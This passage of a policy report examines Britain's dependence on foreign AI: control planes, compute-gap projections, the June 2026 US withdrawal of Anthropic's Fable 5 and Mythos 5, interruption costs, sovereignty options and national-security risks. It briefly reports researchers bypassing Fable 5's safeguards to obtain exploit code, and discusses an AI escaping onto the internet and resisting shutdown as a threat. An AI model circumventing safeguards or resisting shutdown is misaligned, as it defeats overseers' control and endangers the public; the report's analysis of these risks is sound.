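The gap exists because foreign cloud companies run most of the machines through a control plane, the software that controls who can use which server. Suppose a hospital rents servers in London from an American cloud company. When its scan-reading program requests a machine, the control plane checks the hospital's account, assigns a server and gives the program the keys to the stored data. If the US government ordered the company to suspend the account, that check would fail. The hospital couldn't use the servers or its data, even though both would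 still be in London and the servers would still have electricity. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, told MPs that in such a case the physical servers "could become unusable".

Official definitions can hide dependence on foreign suppliers. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines sovereign compute as infrastructure and data located in the UK that the government owns or directly controls, and it includes capacity the government rents in British data centres. The government's control over rented capacity depends on who runs the control plane, the software that manages the servers. Servers rented from an American cloud company could count as sovereign even though a US order could shut them down.

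### The British and European measures

DSIT's figures come from an evidence annex to its Compute Roadmap, for which the consultancy McKinsey projected demand and supply. The figures measure compute by the electrical power the machines can draw, and one gigawatt (GW) runs about a million high-end AI chips. British demand was 1.8 GW in 2024 and is projected to reach between 7.4 and 13.6 GW by 2035. The annex's detailed figures show that these totals cover all computing, although its summary calls them AI demand. AI accounts for 11.2 of the 13.6 GW.

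The annex warns of a gap of up to 5 GW by 2030. That figure compares the highest projection of demand, 8.5 GW, with a supply of 3.3 GW if the government does nothing more. McKinsey's middle projections are much closer together:

| | Demand, GW | Supply, GW | Gap, GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030, highest demand and no intervention | 8.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 2030, middle projections | 6.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
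| 2035, middle projections | 9.6 | 8.5 | 1.1 |

The middle projection of supply assumes that the government ends the delays in connecting data centres to the grid. The 5 GW figure is therefore an estimate of what could happen if demand boomed and those delays continued. DSIT says the analysis is preliminary and is not an agreed government forecast. The analysis also leaves out any large growth in training of frontier models in Britain, which would widen the gap.

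Even an accurate figure for the gap in data-centre capacity would not measure Britain's vulnerability, because if American cloud companies closed the gap by building the missing 5 GW, Britain would be more dependent than before. The capacity that has to be under British control is much smaller. DSIT expects the whole public sector to need up to 0.2 GW for AI by 2030, mostly for healthcare, and says that supply currently meets the needs that can't be met abroad.

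The fullest assessment for Europe is the RAND Europe study by Negele and colleagues. They find Europe underprepared for AGI in how closely its governments follow frontier AI, in the strength of its position in the AI supply chain, and in the robustness of its policies. Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They warn that the EU may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation.

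The 5 percent for Europe and the Oxford researchers' 4 percent for Britain probably come from different counts, since a single count would leave only about 1 percent for the rest of Europe, including France and Germany. Both figures measure where machines are, not who controls them, so the share under European control is likely to be lower too.

The lag in models is more informative because it indicates how good a European replacement would be. A year-old model still drafts letters well but can be inadequate for cyber defence, because attackers may have the newer model. The estimate also dates from 2025, and the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

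### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly access can end. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defence partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported the order the same day. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

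The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any foreign access and threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later gave the background in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reported that other models it tested, including its own weaker ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order withheld little that attackers could not get from other models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) nevertheless considers that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the government's concern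 a factual basis.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it can confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review essay examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use such grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person worldwide.

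The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a model online is an export. A user abroad receives answers but never gets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, which makes access almost as good as a copy. Against this, the essay cites a comparable case that the rules already exempt. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, although a skilled person could work out much of its source code.

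These doubts may help in court, but they did little for people who had lost access to the models. One customer sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and the government lifted the order a week later. Commerce could also act quickly because it did not consult other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

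Users had no access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. On 26 June the government approved some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June, and the law firm CMS later cited a Reuters report that many major British banks still couldn't use Mythos. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused. The refusal matters more than the length of the interruption, because Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

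### GPT-5.6 and the British response

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had a milder restriction. On 26 June OpenAI announced it as a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. The preview was open to around 20 partner companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with new models before release, Fortune (2026) reports. After government tests, OpenAI set the general release for 9 July.

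Nobody lost a tool they were already using when GPT-5.6 was restricted, and British companies got the model on the same day as most American ones. The newsletter Information Matters, in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, counts twelve days of restriction for GPT-5.6 and eighteen for Anthropic's models, and treats both as measures of the harm from dependence. They are better treated as two different risks, because a delay denies a firm only the improvement over its current model, while a withdrawal can stop work the firm has already built around the model.

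The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used both cases in *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July. It warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technologies. The committee called for an overarching plan for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that it also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage. On that view, a country needn't own every layer of AI if it supplies something others need.

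The government has since started to assess the effects of a longer loss of access. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment, which Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) summarises. The economic part covers what British firms lose if they go even a few weeks without a new model that competitors abroad are using. The security part covers whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone patches them. The review was due to finish within weeks. The main measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, concern cyber defence and incidents with autonomous AI, and include no estimate of the cost of losing access.

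The same announcement said that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. A day earlier, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Within a few months, Britain had thus faced restrictions on both its government's and its companies' access.

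### What an interruption would cost

The formula that gives the productivity gain from AI can also give the loss when AI disappears:

loss = GDP during the interruption × labour share × share of work done with the lost models × gain per task × (1 − share of the gain that the fallback keeps)

The fallback is whatever people use instead, such as an older model or their own unaided work. Take a country of Britain's size, with a GDP of about £3 trillion a year and a labour share of 60 percent. In 18 days it produces £148 billion. The Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario for 2030 has AI doing 12 percent of all tasks, with a gain per task of 0.45 in logarithms. If every foreign model became unavailable and the fallback kept 80 percent of the gain:

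£148 billion × 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.2 = £1.0 billion

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of AI use, taken from the same model of the United States. Britain may have a similar starting point, since DSIT reports that 21 percent of British businesses used AI in July 2025, close to the American share a few months later.

| Use of AI | 18 days, fallback keeps 80% | 18 days, no fallback | 180 days, no fallback |
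| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | £0.07 billion | £0.4 billion | £4 billion |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | £1.0 billion | £4.8 billion | £48 billion |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | £4.3 billion | £21 billion | £214 billion |

The June withdrawal cost much less than any of these, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. If a tenth of Britain's AI work had already moved to Fable 5, and older models preserved 90 percent of the gain, the loss over 18 days was about £4 million. Firms that needed Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems were the most likely to have lost more, because older models were a poor substitute for that work.

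The formula assumes that people can go back to working as they did before AI. That is reasonable where AI helps a worker who is still there. Where AI has replaced the worker, there may be nobody to take over, and the country would then lose the full value of the task rather than only the saving from using AI. In the substantial scenario, workers used to earn about 5.4 percent of GDP from the tasks that AI does alone. If all those tasks stopped for 18 days while other AI users returned to their old methods, the loss would be about £9 billion instead of £4.8 billion.

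Other work may also depend on the missing tasks. For example, when a bank's fraud checks stop, its payments stop too. How far the damage spreads depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing ones. Germany's 2022 debate about Russian energy shows how much this elasticity matters in a case where gas accounts for 1.2 percent of a country's spending and the supply falls by 30 percent.

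| Elasticity between gas and everything else | Loss of output |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0 | 30% |

Multiplying the share by the shortfall gives 0.36 percent, which is about right if the elasticity of substitution is 1 but far too low if firms can hardly replace gas. In March 2022 nine economists, including Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and Benjamin Moll, estimated that a stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5 and 3 percent. Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim assumed less substitution and estimated the loss from a gas stop at 3 to 8 percent, while industrial leaders warned of larger losses.

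Russia ended its pipeline gas deliveries to Germany by September 2022, and German output fell by less than 1 percent that winter. Households and firms used much less gas than usual, and importers found other suppliers. The outcome supports the economists who expected firms to adapt. But Germany had months to prepare, unlike Anthropic's users, who had no warning. Germany also had full gas storage by the autumn and a mild winter, and its government set aside up to €200 billion to shield consumers.

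A short interruption can cost more per day than a long one, because firms have the fewest alternatives in the first days after a service stops. If half of the fully automated tasks in the substantial scenario stopped, simple multiplication would give a loss of 2.7 percent of output for as long as the stoppage lasted. At an elasticity of 0.2, the loss would be 14 percent, or £20 billion over 18 days. Some of this output would be recovered later, because an accountancy firm can finish its reports the following week, but a hospital can't make up a missed diagnosis in the same way.

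A sudden stop could also overload the fallback, since everyone would turn to the same few alternatives at once. Fear of another interruption would continue to cost money after access returned. If that fear led firms in the substantial scenario to use AI for 39 percent instead of 40 percent of the tasks AI can affect, output would be about £2.4 billion a year lower, more than twice the cost of the 18-day interruption with a good fallback.

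### Aligning with one power

A country can try to become such a close ally of the United States that Washington would not want to cut it off. This costs little money, gives access to the best models and builds on existing military and intelligence ties. An observer quoted in the New Statesman (2026) reports that even firm opponents of Brexit say privately that being outside the EU helps, because Britain can make its own deals with Washington on compute and models. British officials have resumed testing American models after a halt, which suggests that a close relationship can get a decision reversed.

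Alignment with Washington didn't prevent the decision, however. The New Statesman itself concludes that the June order made "no exception for best friends". An ally that has given up its alternatives is also in a weak political position when Washington asks for something in return.

### Importing with guarantees

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, argues that most countries can't catch up with the frontier and should concentrate on securing reliable imports and having something to offer in return. An importer can use whichever model is best and spend its money on adoption rather than training runs that may fail. Researchers at the University of Surrey similarly recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another, because a commercial contract can't bind the supplier's government. They also want governments to add loss of access to frontier AI to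 national risk registers.

An importer can rely on a guarantee only as far as it can enforce it. In an April speech, reprinted by Caithness Business as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a plan for British AI hardware, partly to secure future capability in chips. The Netherlands has a stronger bargaining position than Britain because of ASML's chipmaking machines. But Negele and colleagues find that Europe's main levers give it only limited influence. Using them would also hurt Europe, which would soon run short of chips if it withheld chipmaking machines.

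A supplier could make the promise of continued access more credible by placing a copy of the model's weights in a data centre that the importing country runs. Washington couldn't then switch that copy off by order, though it could stop updates. The transfer would probably count as an export under American law, even if online access does not, so the importer would need Washington's permission in advance. Developers would also worry that the weights could be stolen.

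### Pooling with other countries

The Oxford researchers propose that Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in developing advanced AI, through a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The five economies together produce about half as much as the United States, so they could pay for training runs that none of them could justify alone. Any one government would also find it harder to withdraw a shared model, provided each member held a copy.

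An Airbus-style consortium makes more sense as a way to keep a good second-best model available than as a way to overtake the leaders. Airbus needed about three decades to match Boeing in an industry where a good design sells for twenty years, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. The consortium's members would have to agree quickly on where to put the data centres and who may use the model, and they would still buy their chips from the same American and Taiwanese companies.

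### Building domestic capacity

Only domestic control meets the MP's test that no foreign power could switch the technology off. Supporters say it also builds skills and industry at home. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, proposes that the British government become an anchor customer for domestic AI, so that investors know a successful supplier will have at least one large buyer.

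The cost depends almost entirely on how much a country tries to replace. DSIT prices one Nvidia H100 chip at up to £36,000. At that price, a million chips for each gigawatt would cost £36 billion, before buildings and power. Chips for the public sector's 0.2 GW would cost about £7 billion, and chips for the whole 5 GW gap would cost £180 billion. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts that plan at £1.1 billion, enough for about 30,000 such chips, or 0.03 GW, if the government spent it on nothing else. DSIT reports that France is investing €109 billion. Much of that comes from foreign investors, so not all of it will buy French control.

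Domestic data centres also leave the country dependent on imported chips. If imports stopped, the data centres would remain useful for perhaps five years, until their chips wore out or fell too far behind. A government that owned enough servers would still need a model to run on them.

### Relying on open-weight models

Open-weight models provide a fallback at almost no cost. Once a hospital has downloaded a model and runs it on machines it controls, nobody can withdraw it. Like Germany's stored gas, the model remains available if foreign supply is cut off, but it doesn't run out. In Anthropic's own tests in June, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which suggests that such models can be adequate even for some security work.

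The main objection to relying on open-weight models is that many of the best ones are Chinese. Their developers could stop releasing new versions, or hide behaviour in them that testers fail to detect. A country that relied on them entirely would replace one foreign supplier with another. It would also be using a weaker model all the time to avoid an interruption that might never happen.

Keeping an open-weight model as a reserve avoids most of that daily loss. In the substantial scenario, a fallback that keeps 80 percent of the gain reduces the cost of a 180-day interruption from £48 billion to about £10 billion. If such an interruption had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the reserve would save £3.8 billion a year on average. Chips for a 1 GW reserve would cost about £7 billion a year if they lasted five years, so leaving them idle would cost more than the reserve saved. A 0.2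 GW reserve for hospitals and other public services would cost £1.4 billion a year, and less if the machines did ordinary work between emergencies. Staff would also have to practise switching over, and the reserve model would have to be connected to hospital records in advance to be useful on the first day.

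## How effects on national security are assessed

Economists can roughly estimate the cost of an interruption in the supply of AI in pounds, because the lost work has a price. Most effects of AI on national security can't be priced this way, and the methods economists use for output, jobs and debt work badly on them.

A country's security depends on how its capabilities compare with those of its rivals. Doubling the productivity of factories everywhere would make every country richer, but doubling the effectiveness of cyberattacks and cyber defences everywhere would not necessarily make any country safer. An assessment of one country therefore also needs figures for its rivals, which hide what they can do.

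The security events that matter most are rare, so even a decade of experience may do little to settle disagreements about their risk. Suppose a country used to face a 1 percent chance each year of a devastating attack, and analysts disagree about whether AI has doubled it. The chance of at least one attack over ten years is about 10 percent if the risk is unchanged and 18 percent if it has doubled. After ten years without an attack, someone who began evenly split between the two views would still give the higher risk a 47 percent chance of being correct. GDP forecasters can check their forecasts against a new figure every quarter.

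The harms also lack a common unit. An attack may kill people, expose secrets or deprive a country of territory, and dependence on an ally may leave a government unable to refuse the ally's demands. If analysts weighted each harm and added them up, the total would depend mostly on the weights they chose.

AI could shift power between states, for example by helping one navy find another's submarines. It could let a small group do harm that once required a state's resources. People could lose control of an AI system, which might then cause damage nobody intended. Fear of a rival's lead could start a conflict before AI had changed anything on the battlefield. Governments need different evidence for each of these dangers, and a remedy for one can worsen another. A government that speeds up its AI programme to keep pace with a rival gives that rival more reason to fear it. Open-weight models protect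 a country if a foreign supplier withdraws, but terrorists can download them too. A country can also lose security without being attacked. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include among their risks the relative decline of a country that adopts AI slowly or badly.

### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) sorts the dangers of AGI into five groups. Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, presented them to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony starts from a hypothetical AI company whose next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre gives no probabilities, so the list is most useful where a government can observe or measure something.

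AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", such as Mitre's example of a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back. Governments can measure part of this risk by testing how well models find and exploit flaws in copies of real systems, but they can't test whether an attack would disable everything at once. Suppose a country could retaliate from any of 100 separate systems, and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all of them would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 500 systems, it would be under 1 percent. This calculation only works if the systems fail independently. If they all run the same flawed software, one attack could disable them together. A defence ministry may therefore learn more by finding out which components its systems share than by predicting when a rival will have AGI.

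A "systemic shift" would be more gradual. As armed forces adopt AGI, it could favour those who search over those who hide, large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or local commanders over headquarters. Armed forces can observe some of these changes in exercises. If a mobile missile launcher moves every two hours and analysts need six hours to find it in satellite images, the launcher is fairly safe, but it no longer is if AI cuts the search to half an hour. A country can test this on its own launchers, but it can only guess how quickly a rival's analysts work.

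AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" that guides people without expertise through making a dangerous weapon. To measure this risk in advance, researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, set both a harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare the results. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. Even so, help with planning alone could greatly raise the danger, because the chances of completing each step multiply. If a plot has two planning steps and two practical ones, and a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing each, the plot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI raises the chance to 80 percent for each planning step but doesn't help with the practical ones, the plot's chance of success rises to 64 in 10,000. The experiments with novices don't measure how many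 people would try to build such a weapon.

Mitre's fourth problem is an AI that acts independently, perhaps by escaping onto the internet and resisting shutdown. Developers can test for this by giving models opportunities to do either. A model that does so shows that the danger is real, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same in real use as in tests.

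The last problem is instability. Countries might rush to build AGI, or attack a rival that seemed close to it, even if their beliefs about its power were wrong. A RAND report models the race as a choice in which each side weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, such as losing control of the AI. A simple version with invented numbers shows why beliefs matter. A lead adds 2 to a country's result, falling behind subtracts 10, and racing subtracts 5 because it makes accidents more likely. The table gives one country's result.

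| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Country races | −3 | −5 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but each will race if it thinks the other is more than 37.5 percent likely to race. If each country thinks a lead is worth 6 instead of 2, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Belief in a wonder weapon can therefore start a race even if no such weapon is possible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response.

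Experts disagree about whether speed makes this worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could add to stability. This might happen if rivals reach similar capabilities before either has time to exploit a lead. In the table, that would make falling behind less harmful. Governments can see a rival's spending and public statements, but these reveal only part of what its leaders believe, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate.

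Mitre also recommends that governments track what the technology can do, let military staff experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. These steps don't depend on knowing how likely each problem is.

### RAND's eight scenarios

The five problems could combine in many ways. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible results. The scenarios vary in how centralised AGI development is, from a few tightly controlled projects to many developers around the world, and in who gains power from it. "The New '90s" strengthens the United States, according to RAND's newsletter article *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). The name refers to the decade after the Soviet collapse, when America had no equal. "Cold War 2" strengthens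 America's rivals.

Which country benefits from centralised AGI development depends on who has the projects. If only a few projects can build AGI and all of them are American, the United States can decide who uses it, but if one is Chinese, the scarcity also protects China's position. If many countries have AGI, the advantage goes to those that use it best, which could still be the United States or could be a smaller country with capable armed forces and flexible institutions.

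As with other scenario sets, the number of scenarios in which the United States does well is not a measure of its chances. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly examines competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. The scenarios also have different implications for allies. In a future like "The New '90s", the United States would be friendly to Australia and Britain but need them less, and they could lose access to its models again, as in June.

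### From a larger economy to a stronger military

According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If so, the differences in growth between countries in economic models matter for security. In the earlier example, in which American output grew by 15 percent a year and output elsewhere by 3 percent, the American economy tripled relative to a rival's in ten years. To gain a military advantage from this growth, America would have to turn the extra output into industrial capacity, the capacity into weapons, and the weapons into effective forces.

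If America's economy triples relative to a rival's and both countries spend 3 percent of GDP on defence, America's defence budget also triples relative to the rival's. But the rival can respond by spending 9 percent. The Soviet Union spent more than a tenth of its output on defence for long periods, with an economy perhaps half the size of America's. The composition of output matters too. China probably had the world's largest economy in 1840, but most of its output came from farming, and Britain defeated China in the First Opium War.

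Industrial capacity is a separate question from GDP because legal advice and software can't replace ships and weapons in a war. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage and the United States well under 1 percent, although the American economy is larger at market exchange rates. AI that mainly automates office work would widen the American lead in GDP without increasing the country's capacity to build ships. Capable robots would increase that capacity, but only after the country had built both the robots and the shipyards.

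Procurement then delays the effect. Suppose a country's weapons last 30 years and it replaces one thirtieth of them each year. If it doubles its purchases, its stock is only 17 percent larger after five years. Designing something new takes longer. The US government chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Drones and software can change faster, and Ukraine has changed both within months during its war with Russia. An AI lead would therefore probably show up first in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and cheap drones, and much later in fleets of ships and aircraft.

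Armed forces also need a doctrine, a shared method of fighting, that makes good use of what they buy. In 1940 France and Britain had about as many tanks as Germany, but Germany concentrated its tanks and coordinated them by radio with aircraft. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation to argue that adopting a technology matters more than being first to invent it. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces.

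Nuclear weapons limit how much military advantage a country can gain from faster economic growth. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, yet its nuclear arsenal is about as large, and no growth gap makes it safe to invade. A lasting lead in output can still make a country more powerful over decades, as it did for the United States in the twentieth century. But projected GDP for 2030 is a poor guide to military strength in that year. Better indicators are how quickly factories can increase weapons production, how long new equipment takes to arrive, and how many military units use AI in training.

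### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

A discovery by AI companies late in 2026 showed how knowledge from frontier models can reach governments before it leads to any weapon or economic effect. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

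The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Private talks with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in the summer, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. The public did not hear of the weaknesses until 2 December, when the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages that week left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was.

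Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The prime minister's office endorsed the American assessment the same day (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). Australian agencies also urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

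Britain has some of the world's best government cryptographers, but it didn't have the companies whose models made the discovery, so it depended on Washington for the news and for permission to discuss it. Countries outside the American intelligence network had even less information. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to accept American intelligence agencies as the final judges of whether their digital infrastructure is secure.

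Every country could still act on the warning, because the post-quantum standards are public. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The main difference is in timing, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Delay matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. If a message sent just before the switch has to stay secret for ten years, the old encryption must hold until the end of 2040 with a switch at the end of 2030, or until mid-2037 with a switch in mid-2027.

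Having frontier companies also exposes a country to espionage. Constantin reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The NSA says foreign spies are "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

The American government's role is disputed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin's summary adds that the administration asked the companies to pause their encryption research. The NSA replied on 8 December that it was not slowing advances in technology. If VandeHei is right, the government can influence both what frontier models discover and who learns about it, and allies have no formal say in either.

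### Whether weaker AI means weaker security

Some analysts conclude that a country using weaker AI than its rivals puts itself at a security disadvantage. Cyber defence is the clearest case. Suppose an attacker's model can find 700 flaws in a bank's software, and the bank's older model can find only 600 of them. Even if the bank fixes all 600, the attacker has 100 left and may need only one. Similarly, an intelligence agency whose model needs a week to analyse intercepted messages may learn of an attack after it has happened. On this view, a government considering a weaker domestic model should weigh the independence it would gain against the flaws the model would miss.

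Others put more weight on how widely a country uses AI and how well it prepares. In the bank example, finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. A bank with the best model that installs half of its fixes in time leaves 350 of the 700 flaws open, while one with the older model that installs 90 percent of its fixes in time leaves 160. Better maintenance can make attacks harder and limit how many organisations are breached through the same flaw, but it can't stop an attacker who needs only one.

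*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' military AI, whichever country is ahead. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI. A country without frontier AI companies can still follow much of this advice, for example by rehearsing how to keep working through cyberattacks and by keeping manual backups.

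Allies can make up for some of the remaining weakness. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) argues that Europe helps produce American technology as well as buying it, and that Washington should offer allies a stake in that technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

Model quality matters most when an attacker needs only one new flaw or when a few hours' warning decides the outcome. Wide use and preparation matter more for hospitals, power grids and ordinary businesses, where known flaws often remain because nobody has installed the fix. Spending on wide use and preparation is also less likely to alarm a rival than a race for the strongest model. But a government still needs some access to frontier capabilities to know what it is defending against. In December, any country could install the public standards, but it had to know which algorithms were weak to decide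 which systems to change first, and the Americans had not published that information.

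## Government scenario sets and crisis exercises

A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips, slow AI progress, weaken economies and strain alliances. None of the models described so far covers all these effects and the links between them. The Anthropic Institute's numerical scenarios leave out war and cyberattacks, and RAND's eight geopolitical scenarios focus on which countries gain power. Some governments therefore also use scenario sets, in which experts describe in words how economic and security effects are linked, and crisis exercises, in which officials act out their response to a single event.

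In Open Frontier, one of the British scenarios, conflict disrupts the supply of chips after 2028 and AI progress slows. Open-weight models catch up with the leading companies' models. British firms get cheap AI and depend less on American suppliers, but criminals get it too, and attacks generally outpace defences. Each of these steps is a judgement, and the scenario has no figure for the chip shortage or the damage from the attacks.

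### How the British scenarios came about

The method comes from the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The office developed this first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, quickly enough to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it in April 2025. It worked in five steps:

1. Choose the factors that matter most to the future of AI and are most uncertain. The office chose capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
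2. Describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030.
3. Combine them in every possible way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 futures.
4. Compare each outcome with every other and remove futures whose parts contradict one another. This left 13.
5. Have experts vote for the five most diverse and informative, and write a full narrative for each.

A single judgement in the fourth step can remove many futures. If the experts decided that very capable AI could not coexist with low adoption, eight of the 32 futures would be removed, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. The vote then removed another eight futures that had been judged coherent.

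For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science revised the evidence and made labour displacement a sixth factor. Displacement had been part of the adoption factor, which mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The office also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. It had deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first set. The other four scenarios are revisions of earlier ones. In Transformation Economy, for example, the adoption score rose from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale, because AI can't replace a large part of the workforce unless many firms use it.

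| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The scores are rough, and Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the narrative but 2 in an annex.

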